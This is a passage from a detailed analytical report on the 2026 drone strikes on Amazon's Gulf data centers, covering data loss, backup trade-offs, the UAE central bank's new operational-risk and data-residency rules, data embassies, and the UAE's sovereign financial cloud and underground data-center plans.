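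Amazon's notices were about customers' data and resources, but some press reports described them as being about whether buildings could be used again. In Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), AFP wrote that Amazon was unable to restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. These are different matters because Amazon could put new machines in a repaired building without recovering anything from the old ones. It was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and promised news on restoring service there "in the coming months". For Bahrain, it promised an update in early 2027, Markovic reports.

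Amazon's advice had changed little by September. On 30 April it had recommended that customers move whatever they could still access to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In the September notice for the UAE, it offered help from its support staff to customers who still needed to move applications. It had also notified "the relevant authorities", without naming them.

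CircleID notes that Amazon has not published how much data it lost or how many customers lost some permanently. Amazon's only indication of scale is that "most customers" had resumed operations in other regions, which could mean 60% or 99%. Customers can also resume operations without recovering their data. A shop that loses ten years of sales history, for example, can still take orders through a new website. Amazon wrote that some customers had used "alternative solutions to mitigate the impact of inaccessible data", which suggests that they restarted without some of their old records.

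No bank, hospital or government agency has been publicly named as having lost data for good.

### How much a copy saves

A hypothetical payment company in the UAE handles 500 transactions a minute. At 04:30 a strike destroys its main data center. If the company last copied its records elsewhere at midnight, it loses 270 minutes of records, or 135,000 transactions. If it copies them continuously with a five-second lag, it loses about 42. If it kept everything in the destroyed data center, it loses all its transaction records and its customers' balances.

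How much data a customer loses depends on the age of the surviving copy, whether that copy is with another provider across town or in Frankfurt. But the copy's location matters if the attack destroys the second site too.

| Newest copy outside the main data center | Lost if only the main data center is destroyed | Lost if the attack destroys both UAE sites |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight copy with a second UAE provider | 135,000 transactions | Everything |
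| Continuous copy with a second UAE provider | About 42 transactions | Everything |
| Midnight copy in Frankfurt | 135,000 transactions | 135,000 transactions |
| Continuous copy in Frankfurt | About 42 transactions | About 42 transactions |
| None | Everything | Everything |

The amount of data lost with a midnight copy depends on the time of the strike. The first real strike came at about 4:30 in the afternoon in the UAE, which Amazon's log records as 4:30 a.m. Pacific time. A midnight copy would then have been sixteen and a half hours old, and the company would have lost 495,000 transactions. With a continuous copy, it would still have lost about 42.

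A company can also rebuild some of its lost data, as EnterpriseAM did. The card networks and the banks on the other side of each payment have their own records. Staff could probably trace 42 missing payments in a day or two, but tracing 135,000 would be a large project, and many customers would be angry in the meantime.

Suppose a campaign that destroys the first site has a 20% chance of also destroying the second site in the UAE. With a continuous copy at the second site, the company has an 80% chance of losing about 42 transactions and a 20% chance of losing all its records. With the copy in Frankfurt, it loses about 42 transactions in either case, provided that nothing happens in Frankfurt at the same time. A payment company might not survive losing all its records, so avoiding a 20% chance of that could justify a lot of paperwork.

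A second provider at home still has advantages. If the attack also cuts international cables, a system in Frankfurt may be intact but unreachable from Dubai, while one across town keeps working. A nearby site also makes it easier to avoid losing any data. To do that, the company has to wait for the copy to confirm each transaction before accepting it. A signal takes at least about 50 milliseconds to travel from Dubai to Frankfurt and back through optical fiber, compared with about one millisecond for a site 100 kilometers away.

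An attacker targeting Amazon in particular may also spare another company's building. A customer relying on this would have to check whether the two companies share a site, as Amazon and Batelco did in Hamala. The safest arrangement is one copy at home for quick switching and another abroad in case the whole country is attacked. It is also the most expensive, and the customer needs any permissions required for the foreign copy.

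### Whether data-residency rules caused the losses

No public account traces a permanent loss of data to a data-residency rule. Such rules are also unlikely to have been the main cause of the confirmed loss in the UAE. Amazon gave up on data held only in mec1-az2, so the owners had no usable copy abroad, with another UAE provider or on their own premises. Most of them had probably not made a copy in another of Amazon's UAE zones either.

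Data-residency rules did not prevent them from making a second copy within the UAE, and the CBUAE's consumer standards even require a backup.

This could change if Amazon later gives up on the other two zones or on its regional storage in the UAE. Some customers would then lose data even though they had spread it over several zones, as Amazon recommended, and a rule had kept them from sending a copy abroad. An Abu Dhabi hospital would be the strongest example, because its regulator barred even encrypted copies from leaving the country. But the hospital could still lawfully have used a second provider in the UAE.

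Bahrain's losses are harder to explain, because Amazon lost data there even when customers had used several zones. Only a copy outside the region would have helped. Banks could store one with a foreign cloud provider. Less is known about the rules for Bahrain's government agencies and hospitals, so a restriction on foreign copies may have contributed to losses at some of them.

Cost is a simpler explanation for much of the loss. A full second copy roughly doubles the storage bill, and a standby system that can take over within minutes costs even more. In a year without a strike, the company sees no benefit from the spending. A small firm with one server in one zone may have put off setting up even a nightly backup.

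Companies had also planned for failures unlike the strikes. Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, said in an article reposted on longform.social that recovery plans assume "failures are localized and technical", such as a power cut or a broken cooling system. A company that assumes this will prepare for a dead server or a flooded room, but may never consider losing access to a whole region.

Relying on multiple zones probably hurt customers more in Bahrain than in the UAE. N2WS's *What the UAE AWS Outage Means for Every Regulated Entity* argues that many affected customers had followed Amazon's advice to spread their systems over several zones. This helps explain why so many services failed and why careful customers could lose data in Bahrain. It doesn't explain the loss of data held only in the UAE zone mec1-az2, since a customer who relied on multiple zones should have had a copy in another one.

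N2WS sells backup software, so it has an interest in persuading companies that their arrangements are inadequate. It also wrongly tells firms regulated by the CBUAE that they must keep their data in Amazon's UAE region. The rules require the data to stay in the UAE but don't require firms to use Amazon, and N2WS itself later recommends a second cloud provider in the country.

Data-residency rules may still have contributed indirectly. EnterpriseAM writes that regulations "and quiet pressure" help keep data within Gulf countries' borders. A compliance officer who is unsure whether a foreign backup is legal may refuse it, even if the regulator would have approved it. The UAE's consumer standards are ambiguous enough to cause such caution, and Amazon's outdated guidance for Bahrain could have had the same effect. Such refusals would rarely become public, so they may be more common than reported.

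Companies with no known residency rule were also often badly prepared. EnterpriseAM was free to keep a complete copy abroad but still had to restore files by hand. No Bahraini rule is known to have required SadaPay, a Pakistani company, to keep its systems in Bahrain, yet its app was still exposed to the failing region three weeks after the first strike. If unregulated companies made the same mistakes, cost and habit probably explain much of what happened to the regulated ones as well. Testing this would require a breakdown of permanent losses by type of customer, which Amazon has not published.

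## The UAE central bank's 2026 regulation on operational risk

On 24 July 2026 the CBUAE sent the firms it supervises a new Operational Risk Management Regulation (Circular 1/2026). It requires them to show that their most important services can continue through a serious disruption. It also requires them to keep their main records in the UAE, even though the country had just come under attack. The regulation took effect on 14 September, the day before Amazon announced that it could not recover some customers' data.

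Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as a drone strike. The new regulation replaces the Central Bank of the UAE's *Operational Risk Regulation* (2018), which applied only to banks. The new one covers all licensed financial institutions with legal personality, according to Rasheed's *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector* (2026).

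### What firms have to do

A firm must first identify its critical operations, which are those whose failure could seriously harm its customers, the firm itself or the financial system. Rasheed's *New UAE Central Bank rules target outages, fraud and cyberattacks* (2026) lists payments, account access, salary processing and cards as examples. For each operation, the firm's board must approve a "tolerance for disruption", which sets the longest interruption and the level of harm the firm can accept.

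Suppose a bank's board decides that customers may go without transfers for at most eight hours. This tolerance applies to transfers as a service, so the bank could lose its app for longer and still comply if customers had another way to send money. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank could have made this argument in March, when its app was down but its website still handled transfers. The argument would be weaker if many customers had never set up a website password.

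The firm must also map everything each critical operation depends on. Crowe lists people, technology, processes, data, buildings, suppliers and other companies in the same group, and the connections between them. Before the strikes, a bank could have used such a map to see which of its services would stop if Amazon lost a second zone.

Firms must then test whether they can stay within their tolerances under "severe but plausible" scenarios, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE financial institutions face tougher resilience and outsourcing requirements under new rules*. They must test their recovery plans for critical operations at least once a year. For critical functions, they must also hire an independent company to try to hack into their systems and show the results to the board, but this doesn't test whether the systems would survive a missile strike.

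Before relying on a supplier for a critical operation, a firm must verify that the supplier is at least as resilient as the firm. A firm using Amazon's UAE region would have found this hard to show in September, after six months of unreliable service. If the supplier is material to the operation, the firm also needs a workable plan for leaving that supplier. In March, many Amazon customers couldn't retrieve their older files, so a plan that started with downloading data from Amazon would have failed them. A firm can therefore count on leaving only if it already has a copy of its data elsewhere.

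Banks probably have to make their existing cloud contracts comply too. Hadef & Partners' *UAE Central Bank Law 2026 developments and the September 2026 reconciliation deadline* (2026) notes that the 2025 central bank law protects agreements between firms and their customers from later regulations. A bank's contract with Amazon is with a supplier rather than a customer, so that protection does not obviously apply.

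If an incident could significantly affect a critical operation, the firm must notify the CBUAE within four hours and send a summary report within 24. The report must describe the event, the firm's response, the likely impact and when the firm expects to return to normal.

These deadlines would have been tight in March. A bank whose payments stopped at about 10 a.m. on 2 March, when Amazon's second UAE zone failed, would have had to notify the CBUAE by 2 p.m. if the deadline ran from that moment. Its report would have been due the next morning. Amazon did not publicly blame drones until the night of 2 March. A bank with its own standby system could have estimated its recovery time, but a bank waiting for Amazon would mostly have been guessing. Amazon did not publish its recovery forecast of several months until 30 April.

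| Subject | 2018 regulation | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Banks | All licensed financial institutions |
| Length of interruption | Banks must recover critical functions "in a timely manner" | Firms must stay within a limit their board has approved |
| Recovery plans | The board reviews them at least once a year | The firm tests them at least once a year for critical operations |
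| Notice of serious incidents | "Promptly" | Within four hours, with a report within 24 |
| Location of records | No requirement | Master System of Record in the UAE |

The new duties are more specific than the old ones, but their strictness depends partly on the outage limit each board approves. A limit of three days is easier to meet than one of four hours. The CBUAE would presumably object to three days without payments, but neither Crowe nor Pinsent Masons mentions a maximum.

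Customers do not get an automatic right to compensation for an outage, as Rasheed notes.

### The residency clause

The 2018 regulation on operational risk had no requirement on where banks keep their data. Article 6 of the 2021 outsourcing regulation set one, and the CBUAE added it to the rules on operational risk in 2026.

| Subject | 2021 outsourcing regulation | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
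| Firms covered | Banks | All licensed financial institutions |
| Master System of Record | Firms must continuously maintain and store it in the UAE | The same, including when a firm outsources work |
| Branches of foreign firms | With CBUAE approval, they may use a system abroad and keep a copy in the UAE, updated at least daily | "Specific provisions", with a role for CBUAE approval |
| Extra copies abroad | Allowed with CBUAE approval and customers' written consent | Not mentioned by Crowe or Pinsent Masons |

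The core requirement has therefore hardly changed for Emirati banks, but the 2026 regulation closes a possible loophole. The 2021 clause is part of a regulation on outsourcing, so a bank running its own servers at its branch in Riyadh could have argued that the clause did not apply. The 2026 clause applies whether or not the firm outsources.

The change is larger for insurers and payment companies, though the CBUAE's consumer standards already required them to store consumer and transaction data in the UAE. If the Master System of Record is defined as broadly for insurers as for banks, insurers must also keep records such as reinsurance contracts in the country.

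Crowe's paraphrase describes the requirement as "subject to specific provisions for branches of foreign financial institutions and CBUAE approval", which leaves the scope of the approval unclear. The approval could be part of the arrangement for foreign branches, as in 2021, or a separate exception that lets any firm ask to keep its master record abroad.

The first reading is more likely because Pinsent Masons describes the requirement to keep the record in the UAE without mentioning any exception. A general exception would be a major relaxation, and law firms would have had good reason to tell their clients about it.

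The 2021 regulation still applies alongside the new one, because the CBUAE repealed only the 2018 regulation and its standards. Pinsent Masons confirms that firms still need a no-objection from the CBUAE before outsourcing anything that could materially affect a critical operation.

### Whether the strikes prompted the regulation

The dates suggest that the CBUAE had written at least a first version of the regulation before the war. It looks like a response to the strikes because it deals with surviving disruption and was sent out less than five months after drones hit two data centers in the UAE. Pinsent Masons writes that regulators' growing attention to resilience "may have been driven" by the conflict, but this is a cautious guess about a general trend.

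Hadef & Partners date Circular 1/2026 to February, which would make it too early to be a response to the first strike on Amazon on 1 March. It was probably not a response to the war either, since the war began on 28 February, a Saturday, when UAE government offices are normally closed.

The numbering suggests an even earlier date. CMS's *New SME Customer Protection Regulation marks a shift in UAE Central Bank* (2026) says the CBUAE issued Circular 2/2026, on the treatment of small and medium-sized businesses, on 17 February. If the CBUAE numbers circulars in the order it issues them, Circular 1 was complete at least 11 days before the war. Hadef & Partners date Circular 4, on licensing insurers, to February, which fits this sequence.

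RegAlert's *Email alerts for Central Bank of UAE (United Arab Emirates)* seems to be evidence against this, because it lists five CBUAE publications between early February and mid-April but not Circular 1. However, it also omits Circular 4, so either the index is incomplete or the CBUAE released both circulars some time after issuing them.

Such delays are not unusual. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Credit Risk Management Regulation* is dated 25 July 2024, but RegAlert lists it under 30 November, four months later. A five-month gap for Circular 1 would be only slightly longer.

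The main ideas in the regulation also predate the war. In 2021 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles on resilience that use the terms "critical operations", "tolerance for disruption" and "severe but plausible". The Central Bank of the UAE describes its supervision as consistent with the committee's core principles. The central bank's *Risk Management Regulation* (2018) already required banks to run stress tests with "extreme, but plausible" scenarios.

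The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates Dubai's financial free zone, has proposed similar rules. Its *CP 170 Summary Document* proposes that firms set a maximum level of disruption, map what each important service needs and test severe scenarios. The document is undated and may be later than the CBUAE's regulation, but it shows that these ideas are common among supervisors and can be explained without a war.

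The start date also has an ordinary explanation in the 2025 central bank law. According to Hadef & Partners, the regulation is one of several that fill in that law, and firms had until 15 September to comply with the law. The regulation took effect one day before that deadline.

In March the CBUAE linked its relief package for banks to the war, citing "exceptional global and regional circumstances". Rasheed instead attributes the new regulation to digital transformation, reliance on outside suppliers and growing cyber threats.

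The regulation therefore probably predates the war, but the CBUAE could have revised it between February and July. For example, it might have added the four-hour deadline after seeing how quickly the March outages spread. No February text is public, and the CBUAE is not known to have consulted publicly on a draft. The war may also have led the CBUAE to send the regulation out sooner, because it had become more urgent, or later, because staff were busy with other things.

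### Whether a bank can meet both demands

Suppose an Emirati bank has two data centers, one in Dubai and one in Abu Dhabi, and its board has set an eight-hour limit on payment disruptions. The bank has to plan for severe but plausible scenarios. After March, losing one data center is clearly plausible, and losing both is hard to rule out, since Iran directly hit two of Amazon's UAE sites within 17 hours.

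If the bank loses only its Dubai site, it can meet both requirements using its Abu Dhabi site. If it loses both sites and has no other copy, it meets neither requirement, because it has no master record in the UAE and can't process payments. If it loses both sites but has an up-to-date standby system in Mumbai, it can restore payments within eight hours, but, as under the 2021 rule, it remains in breach until it rebuilds a full record in the UAE.

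The bank could avoid the breach by keeping more copies of its master record in the UAE. The record takes up far less room than the machines needed to run a bank, and twenty terabytes fit on one large hard drive. The bank could, for example, keep encrypted, continuously updated copies in secure rooms at branches in Al Ain and Fujairah. If it lost both data centers, it could serve customers from Mumbai and send every new transaction back to those branches.

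This arrangement would arguably meet both demands even in the worst realistic attack, because an attacker would struggle to find and destroy every copy. But it depends on international cables, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. The CBUAE would also have to accept that a bank can "maintain" its master record on storage at a branch while running its business from another country.

If an attack destroyed every copy of the bank's data in the UAE, no plan could satisfy the residency clause, and the bank would depend on the CBUAE to tolerate its non-compliance.

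The bank also has to set up its standby before the attack, because copying its 20 terabytes afterwards could take almost two days and the board allows eight hours. The case-by-case permissions of March are therefore a poor basis for a recovery plan under the new regulation, since a bank that applies only after a strike will probably miss its limit.

Banks can also cite the yearly tests when arguing for a standing permission. A bank can't fully test a switch to Mumbai unless it already has realistic data there. Testing with invented accounts would not show whether its actual records arrive complete and on time.

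Article 6.3 of the 2021 regulation still applies and allows a bank to ask for a standing copy abroad. Neither Crowe's nor Pinsent Masons' account suggests that the 2026 regulation forbids such copies. But the new regulation is not known to make approval easier, so a bank can prepare a thorough recovery plan and still have the CBUAE refuse its request.

Insurers and payment companies now have to keep a master record in the UAE and plan for severe disruption, but Article 6.3 applies only to banks. Unless the new regulation includes a similar procedure for them, they may have to negotiate individually, as Policybazaar did in March while much of its business was still offline.

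## Data embassies and the UAE's sovereign financial cloud

The 2026 regulation requires UAE financial firms to keep their main records in the UAE, within range of Iranian strikes. One possible solution is a data embassy, a facility abroad where a state's data stays under that state's own law by agreement with the host. Another is to keep the data at home, but under closer national control or in better-fortified buildings. Before the war, the UAE was exploring data embassies and had launched a national cloud for financial firms. The war led it to consider underground data centers as well.

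### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia set up the first data embassy, in Luxembourg. It wanted the state to keep working through a huge cyberattack or an invasion by another country, which "in Estonia's case can only be Russia", according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. The site would store copies of important databases and, if necessary, run government services from them.

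Estonia and Luxembourg signed their data embassy agreement on 20 June 2017. Its text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that Luxembourg's government sent to parliament for approval. Luxembourg provides a room in a data center, and Estonia pays rent and installs its own machines. No Luxembourg official, soldier or police officer may enter without Estonia's approval, although they may presume approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg's courts can't order a search of the room or seize the equipment. The same protection covers the data, which counts as part of Estonia's state archives.

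A prosecutor in Luxembourg who wanted a pension record from Estonia's servers there would have to ask Estonia, because no local court could order its release. An American court would also have little basis for ordering it, because Estonia owns the machines and no American cloud company needs to be involved. Patrick Houtsch, the head of Luxembourg's government IT center, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia could have used a public cloud but would not have had the same guarantees of protecting its data and knowing where it was.

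Estonia planned to store ten "priority" databases in its Luxembourg data embassy, including the treasury's information system and the registers of businesses, pensions and identity documents, according to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg*. The servers' exact location is secret, and only people with Estonian clearance may access them, according to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*.

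Estonia or Luxembourg can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, which leaves time to move the data. If it is unclear who represents Estonia when the agreement ends, as it might be after an invasion, Luxembourg must protect the data as it would its own archives and hand it over only to a legal representative of the Estonian state.

Despite its name, Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it and that the agreement gives no immunity to people. The site is not Estonian territory either. The UAE's data-residency rules for banks and hospitals concern whether data is kept in the country, and a room in Mumbai would be outside the UAE even if Indian police could not enter it. The UAE would have to change those rules or agree to treat the room as if it were in the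 UAE.

### Bahrain's offer to foreign customers

Bahrain offers the reverse service. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, Bahrain, 2018) allows foreign governments and private companies to store data in Bahrain while their home country's law continues to govern it. Only the courts and authorities of the customer's home country have jurisdiction over the data.

If the law covered Germany, for example, a German court could order a cloud provider in Manama to disclose a German insurer's files. The provider would have to inform Bahrain's attorney general as soon as practicable and send a copy of the order. If the German court asked for help, the Bahraini authorities would have to enforce the order, as long as it was final and could no longer be appealed.

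EnterpriseAM's *Can the UAE retain its AI investment darling reputation* presents this procedure, in which a court in the host country controls access, as the way data embassies work. That description fits Bahrain's law but not Estonia's agreement, which gives Luxembourg's courts no such role.

The Bahraini law applies only to countries and data centers that the cabinet has designated. According to *Diplomatic immunity for data*, by Fawcett, Jhala and Osman, the cabinet had not designated any as of March 2020. It is unclear whether it has done so since. The cabinet can also withdraw a country's designation, and the protection then ends after 120 days. Unlike Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, the law does not bar the local police from the data center.

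The decree settles which court can demand a file, but it does little to help a customer whose only copy was among the data that Amazon could not recover after the drone strikes.

### The UAE's talks with India

The UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, visited New Delhi on 19 January 2026. He and Prime Minister Narendra Modi told their teams to "explore the possibility" of digital embassies (also called data embassies) under "mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement* (2026). They signed nothing on the subject. The *List of outcomes* from the Indian prime minister's office (PMIndia) lists the idea under announcements, not under agreements and letters of intent.

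India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, described a digital embassy as a secure repository for data of national importance and said only a few countries had managed to set one up, according to the Times of Oman's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'* (2026).

The strikes came six weeks later and made the idea look much more urgent. Jeff Cooper, a cloud infrastructure and security specialist, told EnterpriseAM that data embassies could save a government from digital paralysis if an attack destroyed its systems at home. But the UAE had not originally planned them as protection against an attack, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). The January statement supports this because it mentions digital embassies in a paragraph about AI, supercomputers and data centers.

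The talks have produced no public result. Modi visited Abu Dhabi on 15 May, and the office of the UAE President (2026) afterwards published a list of agreements that includes a term sheet for a supercomputer in India but no data embassy. The Indian government's summary, *Prime Minister's Visit to the UAE* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), does not mention one either.

The Indian and Emirati foreign ministers met on 20 October, and Misri traveled to the UAE at the start of November. Prokerala's *India, UAE discuss ways to deepen Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026) describes general reviews of relations, and Open Magazine's *India-UAE ties* (2026) reports that Misri's talks covered investment, tourism and culture. As of early December, neither government is known to have announced an agreement, a site or a list of data to store. They may still be negotiating in private, since states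 have good reasons to keep the location of their backups secret.

Under the January plan, India and the UAE would also host each other's data embassies. India now has less reason to store its records in the UAE, which could make the exchange harder to negotiate.

### Why these agreements take years

Estonia and Luxembourg signed a first memorandum on a data embassy on 14 November 2016 and an agreement seven months later. Luxembourg's parliament approved the agreement on 14 November 2017 (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi 7185*, 2017). The data embassy was due to open in early 2018, but in June 2019, 31 months after the memorandum, Euronews reported that six more transfers were still due by September.

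OpenGov Asia's *Estonian government approves agreement with Luxembourg* (2017) reports that Mehis Sihvart, who ran Estonia's state registers, stressed how complex the data embassy's technical and legal framework was. The immunity had to cover both the data and the servers, and Estonia had to prepare each database to run in another country.

Estonia and Luxembourg were also unusually well matched. Both belong to the EU and NATO, so their agreement could rely on EU law, and Luxembourg could promise NATO's standards of physical security. The UAE and India belong to neither, so they would have to settle jurisdiction, access, security standards and disputes between themselves, and reconcile their data-protection laws, as EnterpriseAM's *How it works* points out. If they signed a memorandum in January 2027 and moved at Estonia's pace, they would still be transferring databases in August 2029.

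As a stopgap, the UAE could keep encrypted disks in its ordinary embassy in New Delhi, where the Vienna Convention already protects the building and the mission's archives. It is debatable whether a copy of the tax register would count as part of the archives, and the Estonian agreement's preamble calls the convention insufficient for hosting data and information systems. An embassy storeroom would also be poorly suited to running a country's pension payments.

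### Whether a private bank could use one

Estonia's agreement protects data that the Estonian state stores. A private bank could not rent space in the data embassy. But the agreement does not limit whose data the state may keep there, so a government could conceivably hold copies for its banks. Bahrain's law covers private companies directly, which shows that a host country can extend data-embassy protection to them. The UAE and India could choose either model.

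Immunity from the host country's courts would remove one of the CBUAE's reasons for caution. The warning about foreign legal proceedings, which customers must acknowledge, would then be much less necessary, and the CBUAE might agree to drop the written consent requirement too.

Banks could also benefit from a data embassy that held only state systems. EnterpriseAM notes that if the CBUAE's clearing system is offline, even a bank with a perfect backup cannot send money to other banks. A copy of that system abroad could keep payments moving, but each bank would still need its own surviving record of who owns what.

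For a bank, though, the years it takes to negotiate a data embassy's legal immunity are hard to justify. An ordinary encrypted backup in Frankfurt would survive an attack on the UAE just as well, and the CBUAE could approve it within days if it wanted to. Immunity matters more to the state, which may be unwilling to give any foreign court jurisdiction over its identity or treasury records.

### The CBUAE's sovereign financial cloud

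On 25 February 2026, three days before the war, the CBUAE launched a sovereign cloud, meaning cloud infrastructure that stays under the legal and operational control of a state or its regulator. Khaleej Times' *CBUAE unveils world-first sovereign financial cloud* (2026) describes it as a platform, with AI and analytics tools, that is meant to host the critical data, applications and services of banks and other licensed firms. The data stays in the UAE under the CBUAE's direct oversight. The CBUAE is building the platform with Core42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, but it is not public how the two divide day-to-day control.

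The CBUAE has not publicly required firms to use the sovereign financial cloud. In Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud*, the lawyer Marie Chowdhry expects "reduced tolerance for bespoke or contractual workarounds", so firms that stay elsewhere may face some pressure.

"Launched" may overstate how far the work had progressed. Officials signed the agreement with Core42 at the launch event, which suggests that much of the platform had yet to be built. On 10 April the governor reviewed the CBUAE's infrastructure program with the heads of the banks. The Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE Governor Convenes CEOs of Banks Operating in the UAE* (2026) reports progress on a card scheme, an open-finance platform and instant payments, but does not mention the cloud. The omission is only weak evidence of a delay, because the statement is short. No bank is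 publicly known to run on the platform, and nobody reported a bank moving its systems there for safety in March.

Saif Humaid Al Dhaheri, an assistant governor of the CBUAE, presented the cloud as a way to strengthen the country's financial resilience. Jessa White, also at Pinsent Masons, sees it as a way to avoid duplicate infrastructure and lower firms' setup costs. A small payment company could get a site that complies with the data-residency rules without building one. If Amazon's UAE region failed again, a bank with a current copy on the CBUAE's platform could switch to that copy without sending data abroad.

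The sovereign financial cloud is much less convincing as protection against a war. The number and location of its sites are not public, but they are all in the UAE, and sharing them concentrates the risk. As a hypothetical example, if ten banks each depended on a building with a 10% chance of being destroyed, one bank would stop operating on average, whether they used separate buildings or shared one. With separate buildings, most of the other banks could usually carry on, but with a shared building there would be a 10% chance that all ten stopped at once and customers had nowhere to move their money.

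Adding sites would reduce the danger, but Iran may particularly want to hit them. In an April video, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, a data center project led by G42, as a potential target, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Liability is another open question. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons warn that firms, suppliers and supervisors need to settle who is responsible for what in an outage. The CBUAE would be in an awkward position if its own platform failed, because under the 2026 regulation banks would have to report the failure to it within four hours, and it would then judge how well they had coped.

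### Underground data centers

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus that the UAE announced in 2025. The original plan was for a single site of 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, sources told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of sites around the country, some underground. The Straits Times reports that officials had begun reviewing the plan soon after Iran's first attacks, so the redesign is a response to the war.

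Other measures under consideration include blast-resistant concrete, interceptors, jamming equipment, and extra power and cooling. Asked about the changes, G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review". Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that some infrastructure at Dubai's new airport may also go underground.

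Most of this concerns computers for running AI models, not storage for bank ledgers or patient records. The most relevant idea is to put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, which the UAE has in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast. Nobody has reported that banks or hospitals would get space in these mountain sites.

If they did, the legal advantage would be considerable, because an Abu Dhabi hospital that may not send even an encrypted copy of its health data abroad could keep one in a vault in Fujairah. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called changes to harden critical infrastructure "vitally necessary". The security writer Bruce Schneier told EnterpriseAM that governments must protect companies' infrastructure against war, because companies cannot bear that burden themselves.

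Underground construction costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). At that price, a 5,000-square-foot vault for backups would cost more than $10 million. The government or a large bank could afford that, but burying a whole AI campus would cost far more.

A buried data center still needs electricity, cooling and cables, all of which reach the surface. An attack on those could stop the service for weeks even if the disks stayed intact. Burial therefore does more to limit data loss (the recovery point) than downtime (the recovery time). Keeping the location secret may not help much, since Iran's video included a map of the Stargate site, whose location had not been public.

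### Control, survival, cost and time

| | Data embassy | Sovereign financial cloud | Underground data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal control | Strong, but depends on the host keeping its word | Strong, under the CBUAE | Strong, under UAE law |
| Survival of an attack on the whole country | Yes | Unlikely if the attack reaches every site | Data perhaps, service less likely |
| Cost | Rent, equipment and years of negotiation | Not public, but shared among firms | High per square foot, total not public |
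| Time to build | More than 31 months for Estonia | Launched in February 2026, completion date not public | Not public |
| Origin | UAE-India talks began before the war | Launched before the war | Considered because of the war |

The building is unlikely to be the main expense of a data embassy. EnterpriseAM puts the construction cost of a high-grade data center for AI at about $11.3 million per megawatt. A room for state registers might need only a tenth of a megawatt, which would cost about $1.1 million at that rate, though small sites usually cost more per megawatt. Specialized hardware can take up to 18 months to arrive, but many of those delays are due to scarce AI chips, which a backup of a land register does not need.

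The UAE could also combine the plans by running banks on the sovereign cloud in normal times and keeping one encrypted copy in a mountain and another in India. Until there is a treaty, the banks would have to accept that an Indian court might ask to see the copy in India. The CBUAE has not announced any plan to copy its cloud abroad.
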